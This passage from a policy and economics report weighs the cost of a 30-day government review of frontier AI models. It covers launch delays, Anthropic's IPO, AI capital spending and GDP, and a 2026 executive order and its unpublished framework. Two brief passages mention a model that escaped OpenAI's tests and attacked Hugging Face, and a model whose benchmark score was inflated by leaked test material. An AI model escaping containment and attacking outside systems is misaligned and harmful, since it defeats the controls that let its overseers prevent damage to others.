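| One month's delay, and the rival is delayed too | 6 | $2.0bn, a month later |
| One month's delay, rival on time, computers busy | 5 | $1.0bn |
| One month's delay, rival on time, computers idle | 5 | −$0.25bn |
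| Review overlaps with the developer's own tests and adds one week, computers busy | 5.75 | $1.75bn |

A month's delay can therefore cost half the profit, all of it, or almost nothing. The loss depends mostly on whether the rival also has to wait and how much the review overlaps with the developer's own tests.

The example makes the harsh assumption that revenue stops completely when the rival arrives. If half the customers stayed for another six months, the model would earn another $3 billion in profit, assuming the developer could give up half the computers. Profit would then be $5 billion without the delay and $4 billion with it, so losing the month would cut profit by a fifth instead of half.

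Another way to estimate the cost is to consider a company that releases models regularly. If every release has to wait 30 days, the company still releases as many models a year, but launches planned for June, August and October happen in July, September and November. Customers get each model a month later than they would have, and in the worst case the company's revenue also runs a month behind.

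How much revenue Anthropic would lose by being a month behind depends on how fast its revenue is growing. At 29% a month, its pace in the first seven months of 2026, the delay would cut revenue by about 22%. At 4% a month, roughly its pace in August and September, it would cut revenue by about 4%, or some $700 million over the third quarter. Both figures overstate what a review would cost, because they attribute all of Anthropic's growth to new models. Some of it comes from businesses finding more uses for models they already have. In the second quarter, revenue more than doubled even though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for part of June.

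Opponents of required testing have a stronger case when the market is growing very fast. But that is also when investors are most eager to invest and a company can most easily raise enough money to get through a delay.

### How a stock market listing changes the pressure

Anthropic sold its shares on 18 November at $83 each, a price above its expected range that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

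The buyers had known about the third-quarter slowdown for a month, and Anthropic still raised more than any company had before. The news may have lowered its valuation, since some investors had hoped for $2 trillion before they heard it. The buyers had also just seen October's $81 billion run rate, and they might have been less forgiving if that had been weak too.

As a listed company, Anthropic has to report its results every three months. If a review delayed a model launch from 10 September to 10 October, Anthropic would lose at most a month of extra sales over the year. But its third-quarter report would include no revenue from the new model, and its share price could fall before the next report came out. Managers who care about the share price would have a reason to launch in September. Other companies' shares might fall too. On 14 October, when Anthropic gave investors its preliminary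 figures, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computers to AI developers, fell by 15%. The US also published worse inflation figures than expected that day, so Anthropic's results were probably only part of the reason.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that shareholders would demand predictable growth and profits. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. It also warned that a safety failure could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of customers' trust. An investor weighing both risks wouldn't always want the earliest possible release.

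Anthropic's shareholders have unusually little power to insist on a newer model. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Directors who delayed a model over a safety concern would have a good legal defense. Unhappy shareholders couldn't vote the directors out, but they could sell their shares, which might make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later.

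This protects whatever the founders decide, including a decision to hurry. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic for as long as they like, and he considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body. The founders also believe that staying at the frontier is part of the company's mission, so they have reason to release quickly even without shareholder pressure.

A stock market listing also forces some disclosure. In the November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, which would trigger extra safety rules. The version filed a week earlier didn't include that sentence. OpenAI doesn't yet have such a duty to public shareholders. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to list in 2027. Investors could then compare the two companies' growth every quarter.

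## The AI building boom and the claim that it carries the economy

Anthropic's computing contracts help pay for a much wider boom in data centers, and opponents of AI regulation often point to that boom. On 18 November 2025, President Trump called for a single federal AI standard and wrote that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine", according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet for a December order against state AI laws, repeats the remark, along with a warning that China would otherwise catch up.

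David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Asianet Newsable reported that he had to clarify the next day that he was not asking for a bailout of AI companies. In May 2026, after leaving that post, he went further and wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*).

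Trump came closer to discussing testing in December 2025, when he complained about states' involvement in "the APPROVAL PROCESS". He wrote that nobody could expect a company to get 50 approvals, according to Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. But a 30-day review by one federal body would be far less drastic than 50 state approvals, a collapse in investment or a complete stop to AI progress. Anyone using these remarks to argue against testing would have to show that a short review could do damage on that scale.

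The argument came up again on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump replied mainly by talking about China. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins." A day later he claimed that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026).

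CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that Sacks thought fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe. He also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down, a challenge that Bolt applauded in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). The question is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's warning in May. If slower progress would halt the economy, it would do so whether the government required it or the companies chose it.

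### What the companies are spending

Five companies plan up to $828 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure, so a company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

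| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220bn | Negative |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205bn | Negative |
| Microsoft | about $170bn | Positive |
| Meta | up to $145bn | Negative |
| SpaceX | up to $88bn | Negative |

The first four spent about $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend about 80% more in 2026. Several banks expect AI-related capital expenditure to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

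Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including $1.3 trillion for leases that have not started, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion and Meta for more than $800 billion. The total includes both short-term orders and leases of up to 30 years, and some of the money is not for data centers. It also can't be added to Anthropic's commitments, because Anthropic rents computers from some of the same companies.

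### How a data center enters GDP

GDP measures what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians add up consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. They subtract imports because the other categories include goods made abroad. For example, a chip made in Taiwan counts as American investment when an American company installs it.

This matters a lot for data centers. IT equipment makes up two thirds of their cost, and buildings and power systems make up the rest, according to a Brookings study reported in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026).

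Suppose a company spends $12 billion on data centers in its first year of building. The equipment costs $8 billion, and $6 billion of that is imported. Investment rises by $12 billion, but GDP rises by only $6 billion. The table follows the company for four years, with half of its spending going to imports each year. The amounts are invented.

| Year | Spending | Imports | Added to GDP | Effect on growth, imports ignored | Effect on growth, imports subtracted |
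|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12bn | $6bn | $6bn | +$12bn | +$6bn |
| 2 | $12bn | $6bn | $6bn | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $16bn | $8bn | $8bn | +$4bn | +$2bn |
| 4 | $8bn | $4bn | $4bn | −$8bn | −$4bn |

A company that spends the same amount on investment in its second year as in its first adds nothing to growth in the second year, because growth measures the change from one year to the next. Investment therefore has to keep rising to keep contributing to growth. This contribution can disappear without anyone canceling a project if companies stop increasing their budgets.

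A delay has a much smaller effect than a cut. If the company pushed $1 billion of work from the third year into the fourth, the project would add $1.5 billion to growth in the third year instead of $2 billion. The fourth-year loss would shrink from $4 billion to $3 billion.

It is hard to say how much of the equipment is imported. Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan, so part of the price of an "imported" chip is American income. Estimates of AI's net contribution to the economy depend on how economists treat that income.

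### Estimates of AI's contribution

The best-known estimate, now old, is from Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard. He calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software had accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. Without AI, he thought, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries might have made up very roughly half of the lost growth.

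Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the share of AI-related investment at 39% for the first nine months of 2025. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, because so much of the equipment came from abroad. He and Furman disagree mostly because Furman's figure does not subtract imports.

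Sacks claimed that AI made up 75% of growth in the first quarter of 2026. This matches the official statistics that Bove cites, in which computing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the economy's 2.0% annual growth rate. But these categories cover far more than AI, including an accountant's new laptop and a drug company's research. Again, nobody has subtracted the imports.

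The percentage is also a strange measure because contributions to growth can add up to more than 100%. Consumer spending contributed another 1.08 points, or 54% of growth, which brings the two shares to 130%. Other parts of the economy, such as imports, pull the total down. The government later cut its growth estimate for the quarter to 1.6%, mostly because of inventories, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). If the 1.52 points stayed the same, that revision alone raised "AI's share" from 76% to 95%.

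A better question is how many points of growth the country would lose. Josh Bivens estimated that AI capital expenditure contributed about 0.4 points in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, an analysis for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. He noted that investment outside AI was quite weak and suggested that AI might be crowding it out, though uncertainty about government policy could also explain the weakness. If AI companies are taking workers, electricity and loans that other businesses would have used, some of that other activity would return if AI investment slowed.

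Advisor Perspectives also arrived at a figure well below most published estimates, yet still called AI capital expenditure "increasingly the entire growth story". Both can be true, because even a modest contribution can account for most of total growth when the rest of the economy is growing slowly.

The argument's first premise, that AI investment drives growth, is therefore partly true. Estimates that try to isolate AI investment's contribution to growth range from almost nothing to about half a percentage point. Estimates that count all computing and software are higher. Losing half a point of growth would hurt the US economy but not halt it.

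### Share prices and what households spend

The boom also affects growth through the stock market. When people's shares rise in value, they spend a little more, which economists call the wealth effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* treats this effect as more important than the building itself. In Bivens's aggressive estimate, the wealth effect adds 0.65 percentage points to growth and capital expenditure adds 0.35, for a total of one point. He called losing that point "halfway to recession", because the economy's sustainable growth rate is probably below 2%.

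Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related stocks had produced about 75% of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A handful of those companies can therefore now affect the savings of millions of people.

The usual estimate is that consumers spend about two cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose when share prices fall. Bivens used it to calculate that a $10 trillion fall would cut consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He thought this "likely wouldn't push an otherwise-healthy economy into recession", but he was not sure the economy was healthy.

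On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index with many technology stocks, lost more than $1 trillion in value. By the same rule, this loss would reduce spending by about $20 billion, or less than 0.1% of GDP, if share prices stayed down. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, investors were reacting partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel and partly to technology companies' spending plans, which they worried were too large.

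### How the market reacted to talk of a slowdown

September's calls for a slowdown give a rough test of how investors would react if AI progress slowed. Amodei published his on a Saturday, and on the following Monday, 14 September, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell by 5.9%, its worst day since 1 July, according to 罗 (2026), in *特朗普抨击Anthropic CEO，称AI发展不能“踩刹车”*. Corning, which makes optical fiber for data centers, fell by more than 13%.

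The rest of the market hardly moved. The S&P 500 fell 0.48%, and several software and security companies gained. CrowdStrike, a security firm, rose almost 14%.

Some of the biggest spenders gained too. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that these companies could stop adding data centers and collect the profits from those they had. Amazon had done something similar with its warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow had surged.

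Luria's explanation helps both sides of the argument. Luria expected the companies to "all stop building data centers" if progress slowed, which supports the link between progress and investment. That would seriously hurt chipmakers and construction firms, and the part of GDP that depends on them. But the explanation also means that less investment can make some large companies more valuable, so a fall in capital expenditure need not make the whole stock market fall.

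Other analysts doubted spending would fall at all. Dan Ives thought Meta and others would use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Luria himself did not believe in the slowdown, because no company had announced a moratorium on training. A stronger commitment to slow down might have moved prices further.

The day is also hard to interpret because there was so much other bad news. Oil rose above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on 10-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Nvidia lost $176.6 billion in value, but figures in 郑 (2026), *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, imply that it had already fallen by about 5% since 4 September. On 27 August, news about demand for chips had moved Nvidia's value two and a half times as much as the talk of a slowdown did, adding $441.5 billion after the company forecast revenue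 growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year.

Most important, Amodei and Altman wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities, while a pre-release review delays a launch by days or weeks and does not restrict training. If the calls for a slowdown lowered the S&P 500 by half a percent on a day of other bad news, an ordinary review would probably lower it by much less.

### What spending responds to

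The second premise is that investment depends on frequent releases of stronger models. Releases do affect investment, because a better model attracts customers and running it for them takes computers. But data-center budgets also depend on many factors unrelated to release dates.

Demand is probably the most important of them. Luria expected Microsoft, Amazon and Google to keep building as long as AI kept improving and customers kept coming. Some of the demand comes from the companies' own products. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, said its investment would support its "core business", which is advertising, as well as newer AI projects.

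In some places companies want to spend more than they can use. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in the fall of 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because there weren't enough buildings with power ready for them. Launching a model earlier or later would not have changed that shortage.

Borrowing costs matter more and more. In an invented example, the owner of a $10 billion data center borrows $8 billion and collects $1.2 billion a year in rent. If lenders charge one percentage point more in interest, the owner pays an extra $80 million a year, or $800 million over ten years. Losing one month's rent would cost the owner a one-time $100 million, and a tenant such as Anthropic usually owes the rent in any case.

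Construction times support the same conclusion. A large data center usually takes a year or more to build, and a grid connection can take longer. Thirty days in a 30-year lease is also equivalent to just one day in a year. A company that signs such a lease is betting on decades of demand for AI, and it will probably use the building to run several generations of models that nobody has designed yet.

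Spending plans changed little in the months when releases ran into the most trouble. The government held up two releases in June 2026, and Amodei made his call between then and the end of October. In July the big technology companies expected to spend $745 billion that year, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026). By the end of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $740 billion, although the two totals may not be exactly comparable.

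Alphabet had $902 billion in longer-term commitments in July and Meta had nearly $700 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*. Three months later, each had added roughly another $100 billion or more. Companies negotiate such contracts over a long time, so this growth is weak evidence about the effect of the September calls. But the companies would have had time to stop signing if the June holds had frightened them about the future of AI.

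Delays could still reduce investment if they added up. If every model came out later, and each review also slowed research on the next one, customers might expect less from AI and sign smaller contracts. Investment would then fall for the reason Luria gave. But this would happen only if reviews held back progress for years, which a review run alongside the developer's own tests would not do.

### A release that frightened investors

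The second premise also assumes that new models are good news for investment, but one released in January 2025 was very bad news for the leading chip company. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 on 20 January, and it came close to the best American models on many tests. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it built R1 from.

Investors took about a week to react. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss in value for any company. Investors reasoned that if developers could make good models so cheaply, they might not need so many of Nvidia's chips. Meta's shares rose that day, as they did again on 14 September 2026, because cheaper AI helps a company that buys chips.

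Nvidia lost more than three times as much that day as it did after the calls for a slowdown, even though no government had delayed anything. The release had changed what investors believed about the need for computers.

Capital expenditure continued. In early February 2025, Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion that year and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the year before. Meta raised its planned spending in April. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the end of June. Even a huge fall in share prices therefore does not necessarily stop data-center construction, at least when the companies can pay for most of it from their profits.

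Opponents of required testing can argue that shocks like DeepSeek might become more common if American reviews gave Chinese developers more time to catch up. This argument depends on the rule applying to American developers but not Chinese ones, and it is stronger when the delay is long enough for a rival to overtake them.

### The danger in borrowed money

The best reason to worry about even a short delay is that in 2026 the companies are less able to pay for everything from their profits. A small loss can cause trouble for a company that has borrowed heavily. In the example of the $10 billion data center, the owner put in only $2 billion. If the building and its chips lose 10% of their value, the owner loses half of that money, and a lender might refuse to finance the next project.

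One refusal can lead to others, because the owner then orders fewer chips, the chipmaker's shares fall, and lenders become more wary of similar loans. A delayed launch could start this if lenders saw it as a sign that a developer would not be able to pay its rent. The loss of confidence could be expensive even if the delay itself cost little.

In its Financial Stability Report of December 2025, the Bank of England said that the share prices of AI companies looked stretched and that it expected these companies to borrow much more to build data centers. It warned that a fall in share prices could also lead to losses for lenders because AI companies' links with credit markets were growing.

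Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, made a similar point to Quiroz-Gutierrez about the wider economy. "If these tech companies sneeze, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia," he said. He also warned that the tech companies' borrowing could make loans more expensive for other businesses. Bivens was calmer, saying that he had not seen the extremely fragile financing that preceded the 2008 crisis, and that half of the wealth people lost then was in housing, which affects their spending much more than shares do.

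Lenders had already become more cautious by the fall of 2026. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Citing the Financial Times, Parekh attributed the fall to delayed construction projects, public opposition to data centers and weak investor confidence. He added that revenue would take longer to arrive than borrowers had assumed. He did not list safety reviews as a reason. One month's figures can be low by chance, and a very large loan in June would exaggerate the fall.

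Parekh expects the industry to build its data centers anyway, but more slowly and with more careful financing. If he is right, lenders are already slowing the boom more than a 30-day review would.

A surprise from a regulator could hurt a boom this dependent on debt. So could higher interest rates, a weak forecast from a chipmaker, a cheap Chinese model or a serious accident with a poorly tested AI system. A lender can allow for a review with a fixed deadline when it writes the loan, but it can't easily allow for a sudden government order with no end date.

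## The June 2026 executive order that cut a 90-day review to 30 days

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could break into major operating systems and applications without human guidance. Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organizations, which were using it to find and fix flaws in their own software. When the company proposed adding another 70, the White House objected, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone.

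Banks were also worried, and Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) traced the push for government vetting partly to them. By early May the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US policy on computer security, had met with technology and security companies. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Until then, the administration had dismissed most proposals of this kind.

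### What the May draft contained

Trump planned to sign an executive order on Thursday 21 May but called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. Press accounts of the draft disagreed about whether the review would be mandatory. IT Pro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* warned that developers "could be forced" to hand models over 90 days before launch. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a voluntary program with a window of at least 90 days. Tech Jacks Solutions called the review mandatory and wrote that developers had asked for 14 days instead.

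Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. The program was voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Developers could give the government a model for "up to 90 days", not "at least 90 days", before releasing it to other trusted partners, so a developer could have offered a single week and still taken part. An earlier version may have had tougher wording.

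The leaked draft doesn't mention 14 days. That figure seems to have been the industry's counter-offer, which is how Pixelmind AI described it in a summary of an Axios story. If the figure is right, the final 30 days was about four fifths of the way from the government's 90 days to the industry's 14.

*Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the draft also postponed deciding what to do if the testers decided a model was dangerous.

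### Who argued for speed, and with what evidence

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, wrote that Sacks and Zuckerberg played a key role in the lobbying. Musk publicly denied pressing for the cancellation, PYMNTS reported. Another explanation, which several people gave Nextgov, is that some of the chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

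The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had also written to Trump urging him to sign it.

Sacks reportedly told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating with the government. He argued that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary program might become compulsory. Trump's own explanation was mostly about China. He told reporters that the US was ahead and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

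None of the published accounts of these conversations includes an estimate of how long a review would delay a launch, or an example of a launch that testing had delayed. If such examples existed, the companies could have supplied them from their own dealings with CAISI. Sacks's point about cooperation also weakens his point about speed. Developers had been giving models to CAISI since 2024 and the US was still in the lead, so that testing can't have slowed them much, though a 90-day review might have slowed them more.

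How much a delay would help China depends on the size of the American lead. Semafor called it "tenuous", while Trump said in September that the US was "leading by a lot". If Trump is right, a month hardly matters. If the lead is only a few months, a 90-day review could use up a good part of it, but only if the review delayed release by the full 90 days and research stopped while the government had the model.

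Semafor also reported that the industry feared AI rules could derail its progress when shortages and slow energy projects were already holding it back. This is the closest anyone came to arguing that required testing would slow investment. But companies lose less money by waiting when computers are scarce, because they can use those computers for other work.

Events have given the most support to the worry that the voluntary review would become compulsory. Later in June the government used an export-control order against Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took both events as proof that the voluntary program was really a system of preapproval. Shortening the review doesn't address this worry, because a government can make a 30-day review mandatory as easily as a 90-day one.

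Some people who accepted the need for testing thought an order was unnecessary. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, endorsed a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that would need no new law. Developers would share any model with materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. The institute feared that a later administration would use any formal checkpoint as a political weapon.

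### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, twelve days after the canceled ceremony. Its section on frontier models is nearly identical to the draft, apart from the length of the review and a formal role for the Secretary of Commerce. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the shorter review a very small concession and the order a significant loss for Sacks's side.

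The order contains no explanation for the 30-day period. There is a good argument for it, though the argument doesn't appear in the accounts of what Sacks and Trump said. By 2026 Anthropic was releasing a new model roughly every two months. With a 90-day review, it would often have finished the next model before the government had finished reviewing the last one, and customers might never have had a reason to buy the older one.

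In the earlier example of a model with six months on sale, a one-month delay halved the developer's $2 billion profit when the rival launched on time. If a review delayed the launch by the full 90 days, that profit would become a $1 billion loss. The people who wanted a shorter window were therefore right that 90 days could be expensive, but they had no evidence that a review would delay a launch by that long.

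### Thirty days before what?

Under the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans "to release such models to other trusted partners". Many summaries wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) says the government gets a model 30 days before its public release, and *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the law firm King & Spalding, also refers to public release.

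Those partners usually get a model in a limited preview. The order does not define these partners, as the law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* states the starting point correctly.

The difference can change a launch date. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 10 August, gives it to the government that day, and waits the full 30 days. It plans a preview on 1 September and general availability on 15 September.

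| Reading of the 30 days | Preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 September | 15 September |
| Before public release (the common reading) | 1 September | 15 September |
| Before the preview (the order's text) | 9 September | 15 to 23 September |

Under the common reading of the order, the review ends on 9 September and delays nothing, but the actual text delays the preview by eight days. It also delays the public launch if the developer wants to keep two weeks between the preview and the launch, perhaps because the first users need that time to fix their systems.

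The order doesn't require developers to delay a release, because the review period is "up to" 30 days and counts back from a date the developer chooses. Companies may still feel they have to allow for a delay. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider building the 30 days into their schedules.

### A secret test and a ban on licensing

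The review applies only to models that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, classes as a "covered frontier model". Its director sets the threshold after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The test doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

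Keeping the test classified makes it much less likely that test material will get into training data, as it did when Astra got an inflated score on ExploitBench. But developers then can't tell whether a model will cross the threshold for review. They have to ask the government, which shares its assessments with them only "as appropriate". Not knowing whether a review will happen could be a bigger problem for a company planning a launch than the review itself.

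The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal journal, observed that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. The clause doesn't limit the powers that agencies already have by law, because another section preserves them all. Those powers include export controls, so the government could restrict Anthropic's models ten days or three weeks after the order without breaching it.

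Officials could also influence a launch by helping to choose the trusted partners. The order lets developers "collaborate" with the government on that choice. By mid-July the White House was dictating which organizations got early access, according to two people cited in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official said that the government doesn't approve releases, which may be true of general availability, but deciding who can use a model in its first weeks still gives the government some control over it.

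### The framework nobody published

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. They finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials showed it to a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not intend to publish it, even though the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* about it.

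Most of what outsiders know comes from people who told Axios about the August meeting. According to *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered model is closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but neither was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies conduct the review, and they asked for models as close to release as possible.

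That last request avoids the problem OpenAI's outside testers had with GPT-4o, which was unfinished when they tested it. But it also makes a delay more likely, because the government's 30 days overlap less with the developer's own testing if they begin only when the model is nearly finished.

During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. It is unclear how strict the limit on employees is, but it could be the most burdensome part of the framework. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a month without the model could delay its successor as well. On the other hand, Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that many earlier proposals had overlooked internal use. The model that escaped from OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face had not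 been released.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. It therefore leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose open models are nearly as capable as the best American ones and worry American officials most. A voluntary American program could hardly have included them, but the exclusion gives some support to the complaint that reviews burden only the American side.

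Some American companies that make open models told Nolan they worry about being left out of the review, although small developers are usually expected to suffer most from one. They fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and they aren't sure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Smaller companies also objected that a few large rivals had helped write rules that nobody else could read.

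Critics from different political camps disliked the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, said it was voluntary "in name only". Representative Lori Trahan, who has her own frontier AI bill, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public.

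### How many models can the government test?

Little is known about CAISI's staff, but its output is a rough guide to its capacity. It completed more than 40 evaluations between its first agreements with developers in 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month. Some of those probably took much less work than a full review of a new frontier model would.

The order tells the government's personnel office to expand security hiring through the US Tech Force, a recruitment program that started in December 2025, but it doesn't directly add people to CAISI. By June the program had brought in 10 employees, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The NSA has many more hacking experts, but they have other work.

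Testing capacity matters because the wait for a review can be longer than the review itself. Suppose six developers each submit a model every two months, so three models arrive each month, and each model occupies a team of testers for a month. Three teams could keep up. With two teams, the backlog would grow by one model a month, and after half a year a new model would wait three months before testing began. The developer would probably launch without waiting if the program were voluntary, but would have to wait if it were mandatory and had no deadline.

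Outsiders will find it hard to check whether this is happening. According to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026), the White House cited national security in June when it told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The tests continue, but the results now go only to other parts of the government. As a result, supporters of testing can't point to the dangers CAISI found, and opponents can't show that the tests took too long.

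### America first in the queue

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior official said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

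People in the industry had anticipated this. In May, a source asked Axios whether a developer that gave the US government a model for up to 90 days could still share it with allies who wanted to run their own tests.

The request doesn't seem to have delayed the launches, which had already happened when the news came out, but it disadvantaged the British testers. Two agencies that each need 30 days can finish in 30 if they work at the same time, but they need 60 if one has to wait for the other. A developer with a fixed launch date will probably drop the second review, so the model gets less testing and still launches on the same date.

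The Trump administration had reversed the policy by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers may again share models with the British institute before release.

### The accord of 29 September

By late September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace, and Trump invited the leading companies to the White House. He signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Duball found no means of enforcement (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told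 reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

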